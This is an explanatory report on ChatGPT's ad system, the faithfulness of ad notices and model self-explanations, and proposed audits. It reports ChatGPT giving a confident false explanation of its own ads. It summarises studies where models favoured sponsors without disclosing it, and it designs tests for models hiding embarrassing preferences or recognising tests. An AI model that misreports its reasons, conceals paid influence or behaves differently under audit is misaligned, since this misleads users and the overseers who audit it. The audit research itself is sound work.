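Since February 2026, OpenAI has placed ads below some of ChatGPT's answers. Users who want to know why they got an ad can open a notice attached to it or ask ChatGPT. The notice comes from the advertising system, which chose the ad. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, that system is separate from the chat model, and by default the model has no access to the ads.

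### Who gets the ads

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test among logged-in US adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. More expensive plans still have no ads, but people who are not logged in can now see them. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or near conversations about sensitive topics such as health and politics.

By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) lists Argentina, Nigeria and Pakistan among the newest markets. OpenAI has since signed deals with two ad-technology companies to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

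In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in 31 countries. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so ads there should not depend on a user's earlier chats. Because the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services that month, OpenAI will have to publish an ad library for the EU.

### How the system chooses an ad

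The system uses the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and the ad itself. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads.

Advertisers can add "context hints", which describe conversations, topics or keywords where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a help page for advertisers, says that the hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. Advertisers can also target places, types of device and custom audiences, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

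EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the next steps. Software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its content, then looks for matching ads. A language model trained for the task selects candidate ads based on the chat. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, calls this model an "orchestrator". Other checks remove unsuitable ads, and an auction determines the placement and the price.

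OpenAI calls its method of choosing ads a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual version, software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.7, so the second advertiser wins. It pays just enough per click to match its rival's score, about $2.22 (2.0 / 0.9). If it had bid $2, it would have scored 1.8 and lost, and the user would have seen the other ad. A notice that attributed the ad to the topic of the conversation would be correct, but it would omit the effect of the bid.

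This process makes a complete notice harder to write than it was for Facebook in 2018. When Andreou and colleagues made an interest a requirement for their ad, everyone who received the ad had to match that interest. A context hint is only a suggestion, so it may not have affected the selection of a given ad. There may also be no record of why the nominating model selected one ad over another. If OpenAI used that model to generate explanations, they would need the same tests as any other model's self-explanations.

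### What users can find out

Each ad in ChatGPT has a menu with a notice under "About this ad". *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), a report by the search advertising analysis company Adthena, found that the notice showed who had paid for the ad and why the user was seeing it, for example because it matched the topic of the conversation. Users can also see their ad history and the topics OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant.

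ChatGPT's ad system is designed to match ads to conversations, so many ads will match the conversation's topic. If the notice gives only that reason, a user can't tell whether past chats or a custom audience also affected which ad appeared.

The same menu has an "Ask ChatGPT" option, which shares the ad with the chat model so that the model can answer questions about it. OpenAI's description doesn't mention sharing the reason the system selected the ad. The model can infer a reason from the ad, the conversation and perhaps some saved memories.

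That inference may often be right. In OpenAI's illustration, a user gets tips for a potluck dinner and an ad for an enchilada kit. The model could reasonably attribute the ad to the potluck, as could anyone who read the conversation. If the system had instead chosen the kit because of the user's earlier chats about Mexican cooking, the model might still give the potluck as the reason.

### ChatGPT's mistake about its own ads

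In the week the test began, a reporter at the trade publication AdExchanger asked ChatGPT why they weren't seeing ads. ChatGPT answered, with a chart, that the reporter was using a web browser and that ads appeared only on mobile. An OpenAI spokesperson said this was untrue and that ads would appear on both mobile and desktop, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

The real reason is unknown. The spokesperson said only some eligible users were in the test so far, so the reporter may not have been one of them. It is also possible that no advertiser's product suited the conversation.

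The case shows that ChatGPT can give a specific, confident and false explanation of OpenAI's ad system. The ad test was only days old, so the model's training data probably contained little or nothing about it. The explanation may have been a guess based on how companies often introduce features. Even without access to the ad system, ChatGPT could have given a better answer by replying that it lacked the information.

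One anecdote can't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake, or whether it would do better today or after a web search. The evidence that the model had no access to the ad system is OpenAI's description of the two systems. The mistake doesn't prove it, because a system with access can also give a wrong explanation, as Google's ad library did for the researchers' French campaign.

The reporter was also asking about the absence of ads. Someone who gets no ads has no notice to open, so the chat model may be the obvious place to ask.

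### Audits of delivery and disclosure

No independent audit of whether ChatGPT's ad notices are correct seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but researchers have studied who receives the ads. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 test accounts representing users from different income and racial groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, or about one for every 35 conversations.

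Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so for two accounts $50,000 apart, the richer account's odds would be about 36% of the poorer one's (0.98^50). The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The researchers could not explain the income pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. The notices could have helped if they were accurate, but the reported results do not cover them. For example, if the poorer accounts' notices cited location more often, that would be a reason to investigate location targeting.

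Other researchers have studied chat models that a company has told to favour sponsors. OpenAI says its ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, so these results do not describe ChatGPT's current ads. They are more relevant to chatbots run by sellers, and perhaps to the Sponsored Agents described in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. OpenAI began testing these agents, which let users talk to a business's agent after clicking its ad, in September 2026.

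In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsoring airlines. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's existing bias towards an airline could not explain a general preference for sponsored flights. In the first experiment, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a cheaper unsponsored one. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much.

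The models often failed to disclose the sponsorship: GPT-5.1 did so 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. Yet Claude had recommended the sponsored flight in only 28% of trials in the first experiment, so a model that usually does not recommend the sponsored option may still not disclose the sponsorship.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% of the time, on average) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). A complete explanation of some recommendations would therefore have to mention both the sponsor and the user's apparent wealth.

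A follow-up study, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), found that a short addition to the user's prompt sharply reduced sponsored recommendations in 12 models. Such an addition could protect users from a bad recommendation without telling them that a sponsor was involved.

The disclosure rates describe what models revealed while making a recommendation. No published figures seem to exist on how often models admit to paid influence when a user asks directly. Researchers could find out by ending each flight trial with the question "Did anyone pay for this recommendation?"

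### A proposed audit of the notice and the chat model

The following design is a proposal. It combines Andreou and colleagues' purchased ads with test accounts whose chats and memories the auditor controls:

1. Buy an ad for a camping stove, with unique text and known settings, in a country where OpenAI offers personalized ads.
2. Create 400 test accounts. Randomly give half of them earlier chats and saved memories about camping, and the other half similar material about bookkeeping.
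3. Turn personalization off for a random half of each group.
4. Have every account ask the same question about planning a weekend away, and record which accounts receive the ad.
5. Save the notice. Then select "Ask ChatGPT" and ask why the ad appeared, repeating the question on copies of the conversation if possible.
6. Score the notice and the model's answer separately against the advertiser's settings and the measured effect of the earlier chats.

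Suppose these are the results:

| Earlier chats | Received the ad, personalization on | Received the ad, personalization off |
|---|---|---|
| Camping | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Bookkeeping | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Leaving chance aside, at least 20 of the 30 accounts in the first cell received the ad because of their earlier chats or memories. If none of their notices mentioned these, at least 20 notices would be incomplete, although the auditor could not tell which ones. The last column is a check on OpenAI's promise not to use other chats when personalization is off. If the camping accounts had received the ad more often in that column too, the auditor would have reason to doubt the promise.

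The auditor should hold the notice to a stricter standard than the chat model, because the notice comes from the system that chose the ad. "I can't see why the system chose this ad" would be an honest answer from a model without access to that choice, so the auditor should count it separately from both correct and false explanations.

The auditor should also have a different model guess the reason from the same conversation and ad, to see whether ChatGPT does any better. The two explainers would be easiest to tell apart when the cause does not appear in the conversation:

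| Planted cause | What a complete notice would mention | What the chat model could use |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the current chat | The topic | The chat itself |
| Earlier chats about camping | Past chats or memory | Only what memory makes available to it |
| A custom audience | The audience, and how the advertiser built it | Nothing, unless the ad system shares it |

If OpenAI lets advertisers build a custom audience from an uploaded customer list, as Facebook does, the auditor could upload the test accounts' email addresses. But OpenAI controls ad delivery, so the auditor would need some accounts outside the list to check that only listed accounts received the ad.

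OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from how long an account has existed and when people use it, so it might mistake an auditor's new test account for a child's and show it no ads. The auditor can't use Temporary Chats to keep conversations separate, because they have no ads. After someone asks ChatGPT about an ad, later chats may refer to that conversation, so the auditor should use each account for only one ad or turn off the setting that allows this.

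Ads may also be too rare for a small study. Lurie and colleagues received about one ad per 35 conversations from all advertisers combined, and a single campaign would reach fewer accounts. A high bid would help, and in a second-price auction the auditor might pay less than the bid.

The custom audience could also help test whether the two systems are as separate as OpenAI says. The auditor could run the same ad in two campaigns, one with the list and one without it, and show them to accounts with identical chats. If ChatGPT mentioned a customer list more often to accounts reached through the list, it would have to be getting information from the ad system. The "Ask ChatGPT" option might be sharing more than the ad, or the chat model might have some other access to the reasons the ad was selected.

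## Which audit designs carry over

Some audit designs that supply ground truth for ads work better for language models than others. The table compares seven. The verdicts and the reasons below are this report's own analysis, not findings of the studies the designs come from.

| Design | Ad version | Language-model version | What must change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cause | Buy an ad with chosen targeting | Put a hint in the prompt, or train in a preference | Measure whether the cause took effect | Carries over |
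| Known history | Record everything a test account does | Log an agent's actions | Keep the log out of the agent's reach, and check results as well as actions | Carries over for actions, not for reasons |
| Nothing selected | Buy an ad and leave every optional setting blank | Leave out the hint, or offer two identical options | Run many trials and report a false-alarm rate | Carries over, and deserves more use |
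| Paired users or edited inputs | Give matched accounts different histories | Run a prompt with and without one detail | Repeat each version and add harmless edits | Works better than for ads |
| Two official accounts | Compare the notice with the ad library | Compare written reasoning with a later explanation | Treat only disagreement as evidence | Mostly fails |
| Many recipients | Find what an ad's recipients have in common | Find what prompts with the same answer have in common | Test each candidate by editing prompts | Useful only for finding candidates |
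| Checklist of properties | Correct, complete, consistent, deterministic | The same list, plus grounded | Turn yes-or-no properties into rates | Carries over with changes |

### Why the verdicts differ

A planted cause may not affect a model's behavior, so the auditor has to measure its effect before judging the model's explanation. But the auditor can plant causes that no advertiser could select, such as a leaked answer key, and does not have to outbid other advertisers.

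Audits that edit the input are easier to run on language models than on ad platforms. An ad auditor can't put one person through the same auction twice, because rivals' bids change and the platform keeps a record of the first showing. If a model has no memory between calls, an auditor can ask it the same malaria question 100 times with the trip to Ghana and 100 times without it. If it answers "malaria" 90 times with the trip and 40 times without, the trip raised the probability of that answer by about 50 percentage points for this patient.

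Leaving everything blank is harder to imitate with a language model, because something always causes its answer. An auditor can instead offer the model two identical options. If it prefers the second of two laptops with the same specifications and cites its battery life, the reason is false whatever the real cause was. Nisbett and Wilson used this design when they asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. Such trials cost so little that an auditor could run hundreds, whereas Benzaamia and colleagues had one French campaign. Blind audits of models also need controls, in this case models without a hidden behaviour. AuditBench included none, so it could not measure false accusations.

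Auditors can use an agent's log to catch a false claim about a file it never opened, just as a test account's record showed that TikTok's claims about comments were false. But neither record contains reasons, so the log would be the same whether the agent skipped the file because it was long or because it looked irrelevant.

Comparing two official accounts is a weak test for language models because the same model writes both. The model may also be able to read the first account while writing the second, so the two could agree because it copied the first. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could say in both its reasoning and its explanation that it carried the 1, and both accounts would be false. A conflict is still informative, as when the models in Young's study mentioned a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

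Gkiouzepi and colleagues could infer an advertiser's choices from the recipients because they had a menu of 322 interests and assumed that everyone who got the ad matched the targeting. Prompts have no such menu, and many different prompts can lead to the same answer. If an auditor can still run the model, editing prompts is quicker and more conclusive. This kind of inference would be more useful for a retired model when only saved conversations remain.

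The checklist needs the most rewriting. Few chatbots would pass its determinism test because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, explanations can vary between runs of the same prompt. This variation is harmless if the model gives the same causes in different words, so the auditor should record how often it mentions each cause. The checklist also needs a "grounded" criterion because a model can easily be right by guessing, unlike software that copies an advertiser's settings.

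### Would a model hide an embarrassing preference?

When an ad required two attributes, Facebook's notice named the more common one, so an advertiser could hide a criterion by adding a more common one. A language model's explanation might similarly mention an innocuous preference and omit an embarrassing one. The proposal below adapts the Facebook test to check for this, using invented numbers.

The auditor trains a model to recommend one of two applicants for an office job. Each applicant has or lacks five advantages. The training examples show only whom to recommend, according to these weights:

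| Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|
| Short commute (innocuous) | 2 |
| Private school (embarrassing) | 2 |
| More experience | 3 |
| Second language | 0 |
| Driving licence | 0 |

In the training examples, the probability of recommending an applicant is 1 / (1 + e^(-s)), where s is that applicant's lead in total weight, whereas Macbeth always chose the option with the higher total. Suppose Ana has a short commute and went to a private school, while Ben has more experience. Ana's lead is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the model should recommend her 73% of the time. If she lacked either advantage, her lead would be −1 and the probability would fall to 27%, so the two advantages matter equally.

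Without Ben's experience, the model would recommend Ana 98% of the time when she had both advantages and 88% of the time when she had only one. Because either advantage would nearly always be enough, the auditor would struggle to show that both were causes of the recommendation.

The test then has six steps:

1. Choose 24 pairs of preferences from decisions such as hiring, lending and shopping. Have people outside the study confirm that one in each pair is embarrassing and the other innocuous.
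2. Train a separate copy of the model on each pair, using choices only.
3. Measure the weights from new choices, each in its own conversation, and swap the order of the options half the time. As a direct check, set a short commute against a private school in 1,000 choices with everything else equal. The model should pick each side about half the time, give or take 3 percentage points. Set aside any copy that does not.
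4. For each copy, collect 50 cases like Ana's in which it recommended the applicant with both advantages. Ask why, ten times from the same point in the conversation.
5. Return to that point and ask, also ten times, for the single most important reason.
6. Have judges record which advantages each reply states or suggests as reasons, without telling them which weights the copy learned. If the judge is a language model, have people check a sample.

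If all 24 copies pass step 3, this produces 12,000 open explanations and 12,000 single reasons. But for a claim about models in general, the sample size is 24, because replies from one copy share whatever quirks its training produced. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that even models with similar performance can explain their decisions quite differently.

If the two preferences have equal weights and embarrassment makes no difference, a copy asked for a single reason should be as likely to lean towards one preference as the other. The chance that at least 18 of the 24 copies would lean towards the innocuous one is then only about 1%.

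A lean towards the commute could have other causes, so the auditor needs several controls:

- Train a copy on the private-school preference without the commute preference. If it never mentions schools either, the original copy may be unable to report that preference at all.
- Train copies on two innocuous preferences, one of which is a more familiar reason for hiring someone. A model may favour familiar reasons, much as Facebook favoured common attributes.
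- Give Ana a second language in half the cases. It has no weight, so a copy that often mentions it is probably listing whatever looks good about Ana.
- Ask the original model, without the new training, to explain the same recommendations. Its replies show how far guessing would get.
- Repeat the test with a prompt stating that the employer is a private-school alumni association and openly prefers former pupils. Measure the weights again, since the prompt may change them.

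Suppose a copy mentions the commute in 85% of its open explanations and the school in 30%, a gap of 55 points. With the alumni association as the employer, the gap shrinks to 15 points. If the weights have stayed equal, this 40-point drop when the preference becomes acceptable would be good evidence of hiding, though the new prompt also draws attention to schools. To control for that, a further version could mention schools without approving of the preference.

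The same sheet also works for scoring a Facebook notice. Suppose a campaign requires users to be on a customer list and have two interests, but sets no location. The notice states one of the interests and adds that the advertiser may want to reach people near Saarbrücken. In the model's case, only reasons in Ana's favour count as causes.

| Explanation | Real causes listed | False causes stated | False causes suggested | Result |
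|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: one interest, perhaps location | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 | Misleading and incomplete |
| Model: short commute | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0 | Correct but incomplete |
| Model: short commute and private school | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | Correct and complete |
| Model: short commute, perhaps driving licence | 1 of 2 | 0 | 1 | Misleading and incomplete |
| Model: driving licence | 0 of 2 | 1 | 0 | Incorrect and incomplete |

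An explanation that gives no reason scores zero throughout. X sometimes told users that the reason for an ad was "not available", which is incomplete but not false.

Facebook's notice and the model's reply that adds "perhaps driving licence" have the same faults but need different remedies. Facebook could correct its notice by copying the campaign's settings, whereas the model's developer has no list of reasons to copy.

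### What has no counterpart in advertising

An advertiser's settings are recorded, but the weights behind Ana's recommendation have to be estimated, and errors in the estimate can make an accurate report look inaccurate. If the estimated weights correlate at 0.9 with the ones the model uses, a perfect report would correlate at only 0.9 with the estimates. An auditor should therefore estimate the weights twice, from separate sets of choices, and check how well the two estimates agree before attributing the whole shortfall to the report.

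Repeated sampling matters more for language models than it did on Facebook, where someone who saw an ad again usually got the same explanation. If a model mentions the private school in 30% of its replies, an auditor who asks once will usually conclude that it doesn't report the preference, while one who asks ten times will almost always see the school mentioned at least once. The 30% rate describes the model better than either result. Plunkett and colleagues averaged repeated reports even though they had set the sampling temperature to zero.

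Facebook could rewrite its notices without changing anyone's targeting, and an auditor could check the new wording against the same settings. Further training may teach a language model to mention private schools while it still prefers their pupils, or to stop mentioning them. But it may also change the preference itself, so the auditor has to measure both the model's choices and its reports after each update.

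The model may also recognize the test. Platforms can detect test accounts, as TikTok's bans suggest, but an advertiser's settings stay the same even if the platform detects the audit. A model responds to the auditor's prompt, and two tidy lists of advantages look more like an experiment than a manager's request. It might answer more candidly than usual, or choose differently. The auditor could rewrite some cases as ordinary messages with attached CVs and check whether the results change. A change would mean the tidy version is a poor guide to everyday use, but matching results wouldn't rule out that the model recognized both versions as tests.

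### What ad auditors could borrow

Language-model researchers check how well someone could explain a decision by guessing, but ad auditors rarely do. Andreou and colleagues didn't need to on Facebook, because their bland holiday ads gave no clue to the interests they had targeted. Most real ads do give clues. Suppose auditors buy 100 ads for products related to the interest they select, and the notices name the right interest for 70 of them. A person who sees only the ads guesses 60 correctly. The notices are wrong 30 times and the guesser 40 times, so the notices make only a quarter fewer errors, a much weaker result than 70% accuracy suggests.

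Prediction gain would help auditors identify notices that are true but useless. Andreou and colleagues imagine telling users that the advertiser targets people with Facebook accounts. To measure how much a notice reveals, an auditor could pair each person who received an ad with someone who did not, and have an observer use the notice to pick the recipient. An observer guessing at random would be right half the time.

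Take the gym in Saarbrücken. A notice that the gym wants to reach adults in Germany fits both people in every pair, so the observer still scores 50%. Now suppose that 60% of recipients and 10% of the others had recently visited fitness websites, and a better notice mentions this. The observer picks the person who visited such sites, and guesses when both or neither did:

- In 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9), only the recipient visited, and the observer is right.
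- In 4% (0.4 × 0.1), only the other person visited, and the observer is wrong.
- In the remaining 42%, the observer guesses and is right half the time.

The score is 54% + 21% = 75%, and the normalized gain is half the possible improvement. As with models, a detail can improve predictions without being the cause.

Blind auditing would test whether the published information is enough for outsiders to catch anything. One team would buy 100 holiday ads and exclude people from 40 of them on some harmless basis, such as an interest in gardening. A second team would receive the notices, the library entries and a list of volunteers who got each ad, and try to identify those 40. The other 60 ads would show how often the second team wrongly flagged an ad that had no such exclusion.

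Ad auditors would gain most from inside access. With the platform's records, an engineer could replay one auction with the rival bids held fixed, remove one signal about the user, and see whether the same ad won. Removing the signal is equivalent to deleting a detail from a language model's prompt. Meta's system chains several models together, so the engineer would have to rerun the whole chain. Auditors would also benefit from the results of experiments that platforms already run on themselves, such as comparisons between two versions of a feature.

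### The bouncer problem

Without inside access to a system, people can learn only a limited amount from its explanations. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and invents a more acceptable reason. Like the person at the door, a user of an online service cannot see how the decision is made.

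They divide the facts about a person into those the service is willing to cite and those it wants to hide. A dishonest service can then do the following:

1. Make its decision using all the facts, including the hidden ones.
2. Find a second rule that uses only acceptable facts and gives the same decision for this person.
3. Explain the second rule.

Step 2 is easy because the rule has to fit only one case. Of all yes-or-no rules based on acceptable facts, exactly half give the required answer for any one person. Le Merrer and Trédan assume the user can check whether the stated reason is true of them and whether it fits the decision. The false explanation passes both checks, so the user can never detect the trick from a single explanation.

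Comparing two cases can expose a false explanation. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, the hidden fact is age. A club turns away a 62-year-old in a disguise and gives the disguise as the reason, but it admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. They call two people with the same acceptable facts but different decisions an incoherent pair. Such a pair exists if, and only if, the hidden facts change a decision, so an auditor who tried every possible person would find any that existed.

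Auditors can't test every possible person, so the researchers measured how often changing only the hidden facts about someone changed the prediction. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict bad credit risks from German records of 1,000 bank customers, with 24 features each. The hidden features were employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. Replacing all four with another customer's details changed the prediction in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

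The paper estimates that a user would need to test 160 pairs when changing all four facts, and 2,555 when changing only sex and marital status, to be 99% confident of finding a pair if one existed. The usual formula gives lower numbers, such as 107 instead of 160 (0.9575^107 is just under 1%). A customer with one loan application has little chance of finding a pair, but a researcher with automated access could run the test in an afternoon unless the service limited or blocked the queries. Finding no pair would not prove the service was honest, because the hidden facts might matter more rarely than the researcher assumed.

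Le Merrer and Trédan describe their result as a formal proof of why Facebook's ad explanations cannot be trusted. The result applies to a user reading one notice, but not to researchers who bought the ad, because they know the settings and can catch a false notice from a single case. Advertisers lose that advantage when the platform's software picks the audience, because they, like users, cannot see how it works.

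A chatbot user who sees only one explanation can't tell whether it is true, like a customer turned away at the nightclub door. The explanation can be false even if the model isn't dishonest, because a plausible guess can pass the same two checks. A hint test searches for an incoherent pair, with the professor's opinion as the hidden fact.

The nightclub logic applies less strictly to ads and chatbots because it requires a stated reason to guarantee the decision. Facebook presents the reason in each notice as only "one reason", so two people interested in electronic music may get different ads because of the auction without either notice being false. A language model may also give two answers to the same prompt by chance. Auditors of ads and chatbots therefore have to look for differences in rates across many cases.

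Even many comparisons can fail if the provider knows which ones belong to an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that a provider must falsify at least (d − ε) × n answers, rounded up, to pass a fairness audit. Here d is the real difference in outcomes between two groups, ε is the largest difference the auditor allows, and n is the number of people from the smaller group in the audit.

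Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, and the auditor allows a difference of 5 points. If the audit covers 900 people from the first group and 100 from the second, changing 15 of the 1,000 answers could be enough to pass, since (0.20 − 0.05) × 100 = 15. With 500 people from each group, the minimum rises to 75.

An auditor who can independently verify some answers may catch this. If 15 of 1,000 answers are false, checking a random 50 would reveal at least one false answer about 54% of the time, and checking 200 would do so about 97% of the time. The paper is about decisions, but a provider could prepare special explanations for auditors in the same way.

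### Who can see inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) states in its title that auditors who see only inputs and outputs will miss things, and the bouncer problem supports this conclusion. The other information available to auditors depends on the system.

| Kind of access | Ad platforms | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs and read explanations | Anyone with a test account, until the platform bans it | Any user |
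| Plant a cause | Approved advertisers | Any user, through the prompt; by training, users of open models and of some companies' fine-tuning services |
| Read or change internal activity | The platform's staff | Anyone with an open model; the developer's staff for a closed one |
| Obtain internal records | Researchers approved under EU law | The same route, for services on the EU's list |

Auditors need someone's permission for each kind of access, except with open models. Benzaamia and colleagues could not repeat their Google experiment on X because X never approved them as advertisers. Plunkett and colleagues could train GPT-4o on random preferences using OpenAI's service, but they studied only its choices and reports. To find the parts of a model that produced a report, researchers mostly used Qwen, Llama or Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic, Claude's developer, did the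 detailed tracing of Claude's arithmetic.

Auditors have no open ad platform to practise on, and they can't download Facebook's auction and run it themselves. However, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to request data from the largest platforms and search engines.

One part of Article 40 covers data that is already public. To access it, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and use the data to study "systemic risks", according to the European Commission (2025). The other part covers internal data, which researchers request through an online portal from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises online services (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). Coimisiún na Meán is the coordinator in Ireland, where most of the large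 platforms have their EU base.

The process for requesting internal data opened in October 2025. Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. That month, the Commission and several coordinators met with the platforms to get the first requests moving, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

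By mid-September, the coordinators still had not approved any applications. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk on the obstacles by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Applicants must work at an academic institution, though not necessarily in the EU, and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. They need a plan for storing and protecting the data, and must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what to ask for, because the platforms' data catalogues are superficial so far.

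For ad explanations, the most useful data to request would be the signals the delivery software used for particular ads and the notices users received. Researchers would have to connect their request to a systemic risk. Discrimination counts as one, so a study of job or housing ads would have a better chance of getting the data than a general check on whether notices are true.

Researchers may soon be able to use the same route to audit a chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under these rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Article 40 applies to every service with this status (European Commission,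 *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*), so it should cover ChatGPT.

A researcher could then ask OpenAI for records of how it selected ads in ChatGPT. Because OpenAI itself would supply these records, the researcher would still need to buy some ads with known settings and check the records against them. It is unclear whether "data" could also include the model's internal activity while it explained an answer, and no approved requests exist to serve as a guide.
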